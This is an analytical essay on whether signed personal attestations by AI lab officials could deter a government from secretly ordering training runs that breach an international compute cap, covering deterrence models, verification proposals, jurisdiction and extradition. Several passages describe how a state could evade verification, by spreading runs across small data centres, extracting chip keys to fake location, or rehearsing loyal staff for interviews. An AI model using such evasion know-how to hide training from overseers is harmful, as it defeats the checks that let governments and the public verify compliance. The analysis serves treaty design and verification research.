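# Whether personal attestations deter violations directed by a state

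## What a personal attestation is and why a state order undercuts it

A personal attestation is a statement, signed by a named individual, that a developer has complied with an agreement. The signer, who may be an executive, an engineer or a compliance officer, faces a personal penalty for knowingly signing a false statement. Company law already uses such statements widely. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could use them too, for instance to back a promise that no laboratory will train a model above an agreed size. (Training is the long computation, usually on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a model.) But the party with the most to gain from a secret training run may be a government, which can order its own citizens to sign.

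In a hypothetical case, two rival states agree to cap the computation used to train any one model. Every quarter, the safety chief of each lab signs a one-sentence statement that the lab has done no training above the cap. In the second year, one of the governments orders a lab to start a training run above the cap and hide it. The safety chief finds out because the lab has borrowed half of the safety team's engineers for the run. A week later the quarterly form arrives, and both the safety chief and the government know that the statement on it is now false, but the other state does not.

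The hidden run is a state-directed violation, meaning a breach of the agreement that the signer's own government has ordered. That government, the home state, also has everyday power over the signer.

### How the signature deters in ordinary regulation

The familiar model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each periodic financial report. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the legal requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years.

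Much of a personal attestation's effect comes before anyone commits a crime. Executives who sign a report can't easily claim later that someone else was responsible for the books, so they have a reason to ask questions before signing, and often to make the managers below them sign for their own figures first.

The penalty applies only to signers who know their statement is false, so it spares honest people whom others have misled. But it also means prosecutors must prove what the signer knew, which is hard. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs testified for the prosecution, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. The prosecutors failed even though they could demand documents, trade leniency for testimony, and find him at home in Alabama.

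All of this depends on the ordinary assumption that the state with the power to arrest the signer also wants the statement to be true.

### What the order changes

Suppose first that the lab's management had hidden the run from everyone, including the government. The signature would work much as it does in securities law. The government would want to keep its agreement and would be embarrassed by the developer, so its prosecutors would have good reason to charge the safety chief.

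A state order removes the domestic penalty for lying and creates one for telling the truth. The prosecutor answers to the government that wanted the false statement, or at least depends on it. The state guards the buildings where the logs are kept. If the government classifies the run as a state secret, telling the truth on the form may itself become a crime. A safety chief who refuses to sign faces whatever the home state can do to such a person, from dismissal to prison or harm to relatives.

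Real governments are less unified than the one in the example. A defence ministry might order the run without telling the justice ministry, and in a country with independent courts the order could be unlawful, which makes a domestic prosecution conceivable. Officials may also hint at what they want or look away instead of giving an order. Deterrence is hardest when the leadership gives the order and controls the prosecutors, so an attestation that deters violations in that case should also deter them in milder ones.

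### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on such signatures has three premises:

1. An attestation deters only by threatening the signer with punishment.
2. Only the home state can impose that punishment.
3. A state that ordered the violation will not impose it.

Therefore the attestation does not deter a state-directed violation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the signature has to refute one of them. All three are overstated, but they can still be close enough to the truth to support the conclusion. The sceptic's argument holds even if foreign punishment is possible, provided the safety chief reasonably treats a distant court as a negligible threat compared with the people who can come to the door this week.

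Whether only the home state can punish the safety chief depends partly on law. To try the chief, a foreign state (a forum state) would need jurisdiction over a false statement made in another country. It would also have to overcome any immunity the chief has as an agent of the home state, and the defence that the chief acted under orders or threats. International criminal law supplies most of the evidence on these points, but it developed around atrocities, which are very different from a false compliance form.

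The remaining question is whether a foreign state can penalise a signer it cannot arrest. The useful records are the indictments of hackers who worked for foreign governments, and the sanctions and travel bans on scientists in weapons programmes. Both can show what happens to people whom a foreign state has named but cannot arrest, though neither closely matches the case of a false attestation. Prosecutors have typically charged the hackers over intrusions into computers in the prosecuting country, so the victims and evidence were there. Governments sanctioned the weapons scientists because of the programmes they worked for, and nobody had to prove that the scientists had lied.

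The home state will almost certainly not punish the signer while the government that gave the order stays in power. But a successor government might open the archives and find the safety chief's signature, and it might have its own reasons to prosecute. The evidence for how likely this is comes from how new governments have treated the officials and collaborators of old ones, including how often they chose amnesty. The analogy is weaker where the old government's crimes were against its own population, since a hidden training run may have no domestic victims demanding a trial.

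The remaining premise is that punishment is the only way an attestation can deter. "Deter" can mean stopping the safety chief from lying or stopping the government from starting the run. A penalty could succeed completely at the first and fail at the second, because the government can dismiss a safety chief who refuses and appoint one who doesn't. A government might also hesitate over a run if it expected a refusal, a resignation or a late form that the rival state would notice, even if no court ever punished anyone. Evidence on this comes from cases in which officials refused or left, and from reporting systems in which outsiders learned something from a missing statement. It has little to do with criminal law, so a sceptic who is right about foreign courts could still be wrong that only punishment deters.

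### What the AI verification proposals ask of people

In research on how states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI, "attestation" often refers to hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that would attest to their own location, for example through the time they take to respond to servers around the world. The main security problem is that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location. Personal attestations have a similar problem, but the home state doesn't need to extract anything because the safety chief who attests is already under its authority.

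Both of the main surveys address violations by the state itself. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced governments will try to defeat the checks, and they expect any cheating to be covert, perhaps by spreading a training run over many smaller data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, likewise count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal a breach. The measures involving people that both surveys propose in response are not signed attestations.

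Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use external devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three depend on people:

- whistleblower programmes, narrow in scope and non-public, which would enable staff to report violations and give them incentives to do so;
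- interviews of personnel, in which inconsistent answers (or, perhaps one day, better lie detection) could expose a breach;
- national intelligence work, including human sources and intercepted communications.

The hidden run in the example is what Baker and colleagues call an undeclared use of computing power. A power meter on a declared cluster will not register an undeclared one somewhere else. But the borrowed engineers know about the run, which is the basic appeal of measures that rely on people. Baker and colleagues also judge that the personnel layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, whereas states could probably circumvent the hardware layers until research on them has made substantial progress. An agreement that governments reached in a hurry would therefore rely more on people than a mature one would.

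The two surveys disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart call both likely to be effective and cite strong precedent. Baker and colleagues agree about the precedent but rate the effectiveness of both as unclear. They say whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie without getting caught. The more cautious rating seems right for a state-directed violation, because a government can involve few people, choose loyal ones and rehearse them for interviews. Baker and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers from state suppression, which could partly help insiders who want to talk but wouldn't affect those who don't.

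Whistleblowing and interviewing, as the surveys describe them, don't depend on punishing liars. A whistleblower comes forward by choice and in secret. An interviewer picks the questions and can compare one engineer's answers with another's. The safety chief's quarterly statement has neither advantage. It is a single sentence that everyone has seen in advance, so there are no separate answers to check for contradictions. Without a credible penalty for lying, it is probably the easiest of these measures for a government to fake, so the sceptical argument applies more strongly to attestations than to the personnel measures in the surveys.

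Baker and colleagues also make a point that helps the other side. If a state refuses to cooperate with verification, others could presume a violation even without direct evidence of one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. If the same rule covered signatures, a missing form would matter even if nobody could punish the safety chief.

More recent proposals come closer to treaty design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed an international agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, and the parties would track AI chips to check compliance. Verification is central to the proposal because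 the parties do not trust each other. Similarly, a rival that doesn't trust a government has little reason to trust a form that the safety chief signs under that government's authority.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues ask what the two countries could realistically check about each other. They look at how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and group the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. "This lab did no training above the cap last quarter" is one such claim, and a safety chief's signature under it would presumably count as oversight-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take further research and testing, along with work with public authorities and industry.

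### Where the US-China talks stand

The governments are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026), though President Trump had been resisting calls to slow AI development. That month the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI, during their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

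President Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, presented both governments' announcements, which match closely. Both include a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

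Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. After the meeting, Bessent announced the leaders' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By the end of the month, neither government had explained how that would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

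No agreement between the United States and China yet requires a personal attestation from anyone at an AI developer. The two countries haven't agreed on a limit to training either, so there is no prohibited run for a safety chief to deny. The nearest thing to a next step is a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), whose title asks what the two countries should discuss next. It argues that incident notification only starts to work once something has gone wrong, and that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Duties of that kind would give a signer something to attest to, but the commentary adds that an idea standing in the way of this shift has already become policy in the United States.

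## How a signer weighs a distant foreign penalty against an immediate one at home

Even if a foreign court could lawfully try the safety chief, the sceptic may be right that the threat is negligible. That depends on certain quantities, and writing them down shows which ones matter.

### The two sides of the decision

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The safety chief's choice differs in that the lawful option, refusing to sign, also brings punishment.

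Penalties can be compared by converting them into prison time starting today. If the chief signs the false statement, the worst outcome abroad is a sentence of S years, starting after a delay of t years. People tend to care less about a penalty the further off it is, so the sentence is multiplied by a discount factor, d, for each year of delay. With d = 0.9, a year in prison that starts next year counts as 0.9 of a year now, and one that starts in two years counts as 0.81. The full sentence therefore counts as S·d^t years. If outsiders have named the chief, the foreign state catches the chief with probability a, so the expected prison penalty is a·S·d^t.

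Even without an arrest, a named chief finds foreign travel risky and can no longer work for foreign employers or attend conferences abroad. Let T stand for these losses. The chief faces T, or any penalty from an arrest, only if outsiders discover the lie and attach the chief's name to it, which has probability q. The expected foreign penalty is therefore q(a·S·d^t + T).

Lying also has a moral cost, M. The chief bears it whether or not anyone finds out, so q does not multiply it. On the other side is B, the reward for signing, which might be a promotion or just the government's continued goodwill. Signing is then worth B − q(a·S·d^t + T) − M. Refusing is worth −R, where R is the expected cost of refusal, already weighted by its probability. The chief refuses when refusing is worth more, which rearranges to:

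q(a·S·d^t + T) + M > R + B

Foreign courts can change only a, S and t. Sanctions and travel bans affect T, while inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers raise q. The home state largely controls R and B.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are all assumed: M and B are zero for now, the chance of exposure is 30%, the chance of arrest after exposure is 6%, the sentence is ten years, the delay is six years and the annual discount factor is 0.9. The expected prison time, discounted for the delay, is 0.3 × 0.06 × 10 × 0.9^6, or 0.096 years, which is about 35 days. The closest real-world check on the 6% is the record of indicted state hackers.

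Suppose the chief would also lose 20 years of foreign travel and finds each of those years a tenth as bad as a year in prison. The lost travel is then equivalent to two years in prison, which discounting reduces to 0.88 of a year and the 30% chance of exposure reduces to about 96 days. The whole foreign penalty is equivalent to 131 days in prison, and nearly three quarters of it applies even without an arrest.

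By comparison, the chief sees a 50% risk of three years' detention for refusing, or an expected 1.5 years (about 548 days). That far outweighs the expected foreign penalty, so the chief signs.

The example discounts the foreign sentence only for the wait before it starts. Discounting each year of the ten-year sentence separately, and treating the home detention the same way, would cut the foreign penalty from 35 days to 23 and the home penalty from 548 days to 495. The home penalty would still outweigh the foreign one.

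How far would each figure have to move, with the others unchanged, before the chief refused?

| Variable | Assumed value | Value needed for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure (q) | 30% | None: even certain exposure costs only 437 days |
| Chance of arrest (a) | 6% | About 78% |
| Sentence (S) | 10 years | About 129 years |
| Delay (t) | 6 years | None: an immediate sentence brings the total to 162 days |
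| Badness of a year without travel, in prison years | 0.1 | About 0.53 |
| Chance of detention for refusing | 50% | Below 12% |

No real sentence is long enough to change the chief's mind. Doubling the sentence to twenty years adds 35 days to the expected foreign penalty, or only about eight if each year is discounted separately. Cutting the chance of detention for refusing from 50% to 47% would also narrow the gap by 35 days. A treaty designer can therefore gain as much by slightly reducing that chance as by doubling the sentence.

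Outsiders have some influence on R. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests asylum guarantees that cover a whistleblower's family. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), protects people who report falsified declarations and makes mistreating them a separate violation, but this may not deter a government that is already hiding a training run.

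Changing both risks at once narrows the gap between the two penalties more than changing either alone. If the chance of exposure doubled to 60% and the risk of detention halved to 25%, the foreign penalty would be 262 days and the penalty at home for refusing would be 274. The signer would then refuse if M, the dislike of lying, were worth more than about 12 days in prison, compared with 417 days under the original figures.

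### Certainty, speed and severity

Most research on ordinary crime contradicts the formula's assumption that doubling the chance of arrest has the same effect as doubling the sentence. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

Nagin's *Deterrence* singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, with results ranging from a large effect to none. The large effect came from a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, in which an imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay, was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court-ordered fines. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law by comparing people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest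 rates were about 20% lower in the two-strike group, a real effect but a small one given that this group faced 25 years or more for a third strike.

The other three studies found no clear deterrent effect. Raphael and Ludwig examined Project Exile, which exposed felons who committed gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, to much longer federal sentences. They compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests, and Richmond with similar cities, and saw no apparent deterrence. Lee and McCrary checked Florida records for a sudden fall in offending at 18, when adult courts take over, and found a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men and found that their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but found no convincing evidence that their behavior changed.

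Some evidence does suggest that more severe penalties deter crime better. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early, but those who reoffended could have to serve the rest of their old sentence on top of the new one. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each 10% increase in the prospective sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving points out another possible explanation, which is that the prisoners with the most time left to serve had also spent the least time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, and those prisons may themselves make people more likely to offend.

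The same pardon yields an estimate of d. If people discount the future, each extra year on a sentence deters less than the year before, and the rate at which the effect fades reveals how heavily they discount. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, estimated an average yearly factor of 0.74. At that rate, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only 22% worse for the offender, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it 5% worse. With a more conventional factor of 0.95, the increases would be 77% and 60%. (Coefficient Giving's worry about time already served applies to this estimate too, since it relies on the same differences between prisoners.)

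A discount factor of 0.74 would reduce the safety chief's foreign penalty from 131 days to 53. But the chief isn't much like the released prisoners, only 3% of whom had completed secondary school. For the highly educated among them, Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated a factor of 0.99, which would raise the penalty to 261 days. That is still less than half the penalty for refusing, so even a very patient chief would sign.

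Signers may also differ from burglars and car thieves in their attitude to risk. Becker showed that a given percentage increase in the probability of punishment deters more than the same increase in its severity only if the offender likes risk. For people who dislike risk, severity matters more. The studies of burglars and car thieves may therefore understate how much a cautious professional would fear a ten-year sentence, although that professional would fear detention at home for the same reason.

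The cleanest evidence on whether more certain punishment deters crime comes from Denmark, which greatly expanded its DNA database of offenders. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, found that registration cut reoffending within a year by up to 42%, and that a 1% higher chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. These results are less encouraging for raising q than they look, because Danish police can usually arrest a burglar they identify, while a foreign prosecutor who identifies the safety chief can't make an arrest.

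Research on domestic deterrence applies only in part to a signer who faces a foreign penalty. Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into the probabilities of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sanction, and almost all the evidence concerns apprehension. In a domestic case, apprehension means both identifying the offender and arresting them. When a state directs the violation, a foreign government may be able to identify the signer but not arrest them. Durlauf and Nagin regard the police as the most important actors in deterrence, and the foreign government has no police in the signer's country.

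Nagin also thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence stops people from trying, rather than by catching them afterwards. In one randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols at high-crime spots in Minneapolis, and crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. The effect seems to depend on the crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud rose much less. A false attestation is closer to fraud than to robbery. The nearest equivalent to a patrol would be an inspector inside the lab, who would deter the hidden run more than the false attestation.

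Being caught can harm a person before any sentence, because friends, relatives and employers react to the arrest itself. Nagin suggests that this informal harm may far exceed the formal penalties, and it is one reason why certainty matters more than severity. It belongs in T in the formula. The amount of harm to the safety chief depends on whose opinion the chief cares about, since a foreign indictment that might ruin a career in London might help one at home.

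Experts are less sure how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2024) ranks it second in importance, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin points out that researchers have paid it little attention and that even the theory is ambiguous, since someone facing prison may reasonably prefer to get it over with. A chief who spends six years fearing arrest on every trip suffers during the wait, and the discount factor d^t leaves out that suffering. However, people may discount hyperbolically, marking down a penalty steeply over the first stretch of delay and only slowly after that. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), a model of drink-driving that allows for this, uses the example of a 10% chance of a $200 fine or six hours in jail, one day after the offence. A penalty that close keeps nearly all its force, and so does a visit from the home security service within days.

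The research therefore mostly suggests that the home state's threat will influence a signer more than the foreign penalty. The most effective threat in Nagin's five studies was of a short punishment that was likely and imminent. Detention for refusing to sign is likely and imminent, and it needn't be long.

### Foreign tribunals and harsher local penalties

Ku and Nzelibe (2006), in *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?*, applied the economic model to people whom international courts might try for atrocities. They argued that a foreign sanction adds little where local sanctions are already harsher and more likely. They used 785 participants in African coups and coup plots between 1955 and 2003 as a stand-in for likely defendants. About 28% were executed, murdered or died in prison, and another 22% went to prison or into exile. International tribunals,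 by contrast, cannot impose the death penalty. The percentages probably overstate the danger, because when people in the same coup met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe recorded the worst one.

Coup plotters are also poor stand-ins for people who refuse orders. A plotter's local and foreign penalties both discourage violence, so the foreign one is at worst redundant. The safety chief faces a local penalty for refusing and a foreign one for obeying. This makes the chief harder to deter overall, but it also means that each day added to the foreign penalty offsets a day of the local one.

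Later work on the International Criminal Court has been more favourable. A review of the evidence in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, concluded that the court's intervention appears to deter atrocities but mostly fails to help end civil wars. *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* (2026) summarises both camps, including Appel's finding that states which joined the court commit fewer abuses because of the damage to their reputation, and Cronin-Furman's argument that leaders who order atrocities for tactical reasons have too much at stake for prosecution to deter them. A government that orders a secret training run to get ahead of a rival seems closer to the leaders Cronin-Furman describes. None of this work isolates the choice of a subordinate who must sign something.

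### Signers who do not do the sum

The chief doesn't know q or a and must act on a guess, and people often guess badly about the law. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite a 1968 Californian study in which 62% of prisoners knew the maximum penalties for various serious crimes, compared with 25% of other people. A signer with no criminal record may know little about the penalties under a foreign statute. Printing the penalty on the form would help the signer estimate S, but the signer would still have to rely on rumour to judge the chance of arrest. According to a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, even draconian punishment deters poorly if people think they are unlikely to be caught.

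Errors in judging risk can also strengthen the treaty's deterrent effect. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), crediting Durlauf and Nagin, explains that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so small changes in a very low perceived risk may have large effects. In the example, the joint chance of exposure and arrest is 1.8%. If it feels like 10%, the expected prison penalty rises from 35 days to 194, and the whole foreign penalty rises to 290. The chance would have to feel like 23% before the chief refused. A single well-publicised arrest at an airport might raise the perceived risk that far for some people. But a government can exploit the same tendency, for example by creating a small risk of harm to the chief's brother.

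Some people refuse on principle, and for them M is very large. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least 43% feared retaliation beforehand but went ahead anyway. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats.

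These cases prove that M can exceed a substantial R, but not how often it does, because the lists contain only people who spoke up, and mostly famous ones. Nearly three quarters of the cases were in the United States, and many involved private companies, which can fire an employee but can't imprison one. The whistleblowers also had more time than the safety chief, who has a week. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Beri and Baker's impression was that many were highly distressed and that this probably affected their decisions, so few of them may have decided by comparing expected consequences.

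An attestation has the advantage that a chief hiding a run must put their name to something false. An employee who knows about the run and merely keeps quiet can think of that as minding their own business. If people find an active lie harder to live with than silence, the signature raises M without help from any foreign court. The size of the increase is unknown and surely varies with loyalty, since a chief who believes that the run protects the country may feel no shame in denying it to a rival. Baker and colleagues are likewise unsure that stronger incentives for whistleblowers would overcome a government's efforts to keep staff loyal.

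## Which foreign court could try a false statement made abroad

The risk of arrest abroad can deter a signer only if some foreign state has a law against the false statement and may lawfully apply it to someone who signed in another country. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), part of a handbook for judges, distinguishes the power to make a law cover conduct abroad from the power to enforce it. States have some freedom over what their laws cover, but they can mostly enforce them only within their own territory, and one country's police can't make arrests in another without its consent. A foreign state could therefore make the safety chief's lie a crime but would still have to wait for the chief to travel before making an arrest.

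### The five grounds for jurisdiction

International law recognises five grounds on which a state may apply its criminal law: the conduct took place on its territory, the offender is its national, the conduct threatens its vital interests, the victim is its national, or the crime is one of the few so serious that any state may try it.

Territory is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction, and here it favours the home state, because the chief signed the form there. Another state can claim territorial jurisdiction only if part of the offence took place on its soil or the offence had substantial effects there. The rival state could argue that the false form led it to hold back its own labs. But it would probably have to prove that it relied on the form, which would be hard because a government wary enough to demand signatures will also have been relying on satellite images and informants.

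Nationality also favours the home state, except that a foreign state may regulate its own citizens wherever they are. Its law can therefore cover a safety chief who is a citizen of both states, or one of its citizens who works at the lab abroad.

The victim's nationality gives a foreign court very little basis for jurisdiction. A hidden training run may have no individual victims, and a competing company that lost money by obeying the cap is a weak substitute. Universal jurisdiction requires no link to the prosecuting state, but it covers crimes such as genocide, torture, piracy, hijacking and war crimes, and does not extend to making a false statement on a compliance form.

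That leaves the protective principle, under which a state may punish foreigners for conduct abroad that threatens its security or a few essential government functions. Standard examples include espionage, counterfeiting the state's money and lying under oath to its consuls.

The closest precedent for the safety chief is a visa case, *United States of America v. Jean Philomena Pizzarusso* (1968). In March 1965 Jean Pizzarusso, a Canadian citizen, applied for an American immigrant visa at the US consulate in Montreal and falsely swore that she had never been arrested. The authorities arrested her in New York the next year, and a federal court convicted her and gave her a suspended one-year prison sentence and two years' probation. On appeal she argued only that an American court had no jurisdiction over what a Canadian had said in Canada. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction under the protective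 principle. The crime was complete when she lied to the consul, so it made no difference that she later entered the United States. The prosecution did not have to show any actual effect in the United States, because potential harm to a government function was enough.

Under the reasoning in *Pizzarusso*, the rival state's prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone relied on the form. But Canada, unlike a state directing a violation, had not ordered Pizzarusso to lie and had no secret to protect. The Second Circuit also described the protective principle as covering only conduct that developed legal systems generally treat as a crime. Perjury easily meets that test, but a false statement about the size of a training run might not, at least until many countries had made it a crime.

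### Where the signer files the form

Pizzarusso lied directly to an American official. How closely the safety chief's case resembles hers depends on who receives the form.

If the chief sends the false statement to the rival government, the resemblance is strong. The rival can invoke the protective principle, and it may also have a claim to territorial jurisdiction because it received the statement in its territory.

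The rival has a weaker case for prosecuting if the form goes to an international agency, since the agency is not part of its government. The country that hosts the agency might claim that part of the offence happened there. If the agency were in Vienna, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, Austria could in theory prosecute, though it might be reluctant to.

A foreign prosecutor's case is weakest when the form stays with a regulator at home. That regulator answers to the government that ordered the run, so the form deceives no one in authority there. The rival receives the home state's own assurance instead, and no criminal court can try a state for a diplomatic lie. The prosecutor would have to argue that the chief joined in the state's deception through a document the chief never sent abroad.

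*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new international agency before training began. A false report would therefore be a false statement by the government, and no individual would need to have signed it. If the treaty also required a personal attestation, the person who signed it could be prosecuted. Addressing the attestation to every party to the treaty would give each of them a stronger claim to try the case.

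### Duties to extradite or prosecute

Jurisdiction permits a state to act but does not require it to. A third country where the chief changes planes might well prefer to do nothing, and a duty to extradite or prosecute is meant to prevent that.

The Convention against Torture of 1984 imposes such a duty. Each party must give its courts jurisdiction over a suspected torturer present on its territory, even if the suspect, the victims and the crime are all foreign. It must make a preliminary inquiry immediately, and must then submit the case to its prosecutors unless it extradites the suspect.

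The leading case on these duties is the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), usually called *Belgium v. Senegal*. Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, fled to Senegal after his overthrow. Chadians filed a complaint against him in Dakar in 2000, but Senegal's courts ruled that they lacked jurisdiction because the country had never passed the necessary law. Belgium asked for his extradition in 2005. Senegal refused, referred the matter to the African Union, changed its law in 2007 and then said it lacked the money for a trial. Belgium sued in 2009.

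The court found that Senegal had broken the convention, and several of its reasons matter for an AI agreement:

- Any party to the convention could sue Senegal, whether or not it had a special interest in the case.
- Senegal should have begun an inquiry by 2000 at the latest, when it received the first complaint.
- The duty to submit the case to prosecutors did not depend on an extradition request. Extradition was an option that would have released Senegal from that duty.
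- Neither the cost of a trial, nor Senegal's own law, nor the referral to the African Union excused the delay.
- The duty covered only acts committed after the convention took effect for Senegal in 1987.

Belgium also argued that Senegal had a duty to prosecute under customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The court decided that it had no jurisdiction over that claim. Judge Abraham, writing separately, would have heard the claim and rejected it, because he found no customary rule that obliges a state to prosecute foreigners for war crimes or crimes against humanity committed abroad against other foreigners. If custom doesn't require states to prosecute those crimes, it won't require them to prosecute a false attestation, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to write that duty into the agreement.

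Even a written duty can take many years to enforce. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016, sixteen years after the first complaint. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier example, a sentence sixteen years away carries less than a fifth of the weight of an immediate one. Habré was also living in Senegal, whereas a safety chief who stays at home never triggers the duty in another country. Even a treaty with a hundred parties couldn't make arrest likely for someone who doesn't travel, although it would make many more destinations unsafe.

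### The Harvard Sussex draft

The nearest model for turning a state's treaty violation into an individual crime comes from chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mainly bind states. The chemical treaty also requires each party to punish its own nationals for violations anywhere. But neither treaty obliges a party to prosecute a foreigner who made weapons elsewhere and then turns up on its territory, a gap that the OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) described. (The OPCW is the body that oversees the chemical treaty.)

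To close the gap, the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group based at the two universities, wrote the *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing … Biological or Chemical Weapons* and published a version in its *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998). The draft makes it a crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, stockpile or use biological or chemical weapons, or to order or assist such work. It explicitly covers government officials, which makes it a better model for a state-directed violation than most treaties on terrorism. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* points out that the convention on terrorist bombings exempts armed forces on official duty, and that the Security Council's Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction applies only to non-state actors.

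One of the commentary's examples is close to the safety chief's situation. State A develops prohibited weapons and threatens its neighbour, State B. Under the draft, B could claim jurisdiction over the people responsible because they had threatened its security, and any party that found them would have to detain them and extradite them to B on request.

It is less clear whether a country with no link to the case could hold the trial itself. According to the OPCW article, each party would have to take jurisdiction over any offender on its territory, regardless of nationality or where the crime took place. According to the Commentary, a party with no other link to the crime must do this only when someone has used the weapons. The draft's wording seems to favour the broader reading. The difference matters for AI because a hidden training run is more like developing a weapon than using one, and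 a false statement about the run is even further from use.

In 2002 the Netherlands presented the draft to a legal working group of the European Union, and the British government said it was ready to see the measure taken forward. It is still only a draft. By 2008 the biological treaty had 161 parties and the chemical treaty 183, but governments did not adopt a matching crime for individuals. Limits on AI training would start with far less agreement than those bans had.

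A note to the draft AI treaty makes a more ambitious suggestion, that the parties might explore widening crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at the expense of everyone else on Earth. States could discuss the definition as they negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity. *Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* (Sadat 2026) describes a four-year process for preparing and negotiating that treaty, starting on 19 January 2026. But Sadat wants it to rest on principles that go back to the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials, and the existing crime requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The note's suggestion is also aimed at people who build superintelligence, so a safety chief who lied about somebody else's training run would be an accomplice at most.

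### What could block an extradition

Suppose the safety chief flies to a third country for a conference, and the rival state asks that country to extradite the chief. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists the usual grounds for refusal, and several would help the chief.

Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime both in the state that wants the suspect and in the state that has them. The home state's law doesn't matter here, so that state can't protect the chief by legalising the lie. The crime must also be fairly serious, which the U.S. State Department defines as generally punishable by more than a year in prison. American courts ask only whether both countries would punish the act, whatever they call it, but some other countries interpret the dual-crime requirement more narrowly. A 1974 treaty between the United States and Denmark lists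 false statements to a government agency among its extraditable offences. Wording like that might not cover a lie to an international agency.

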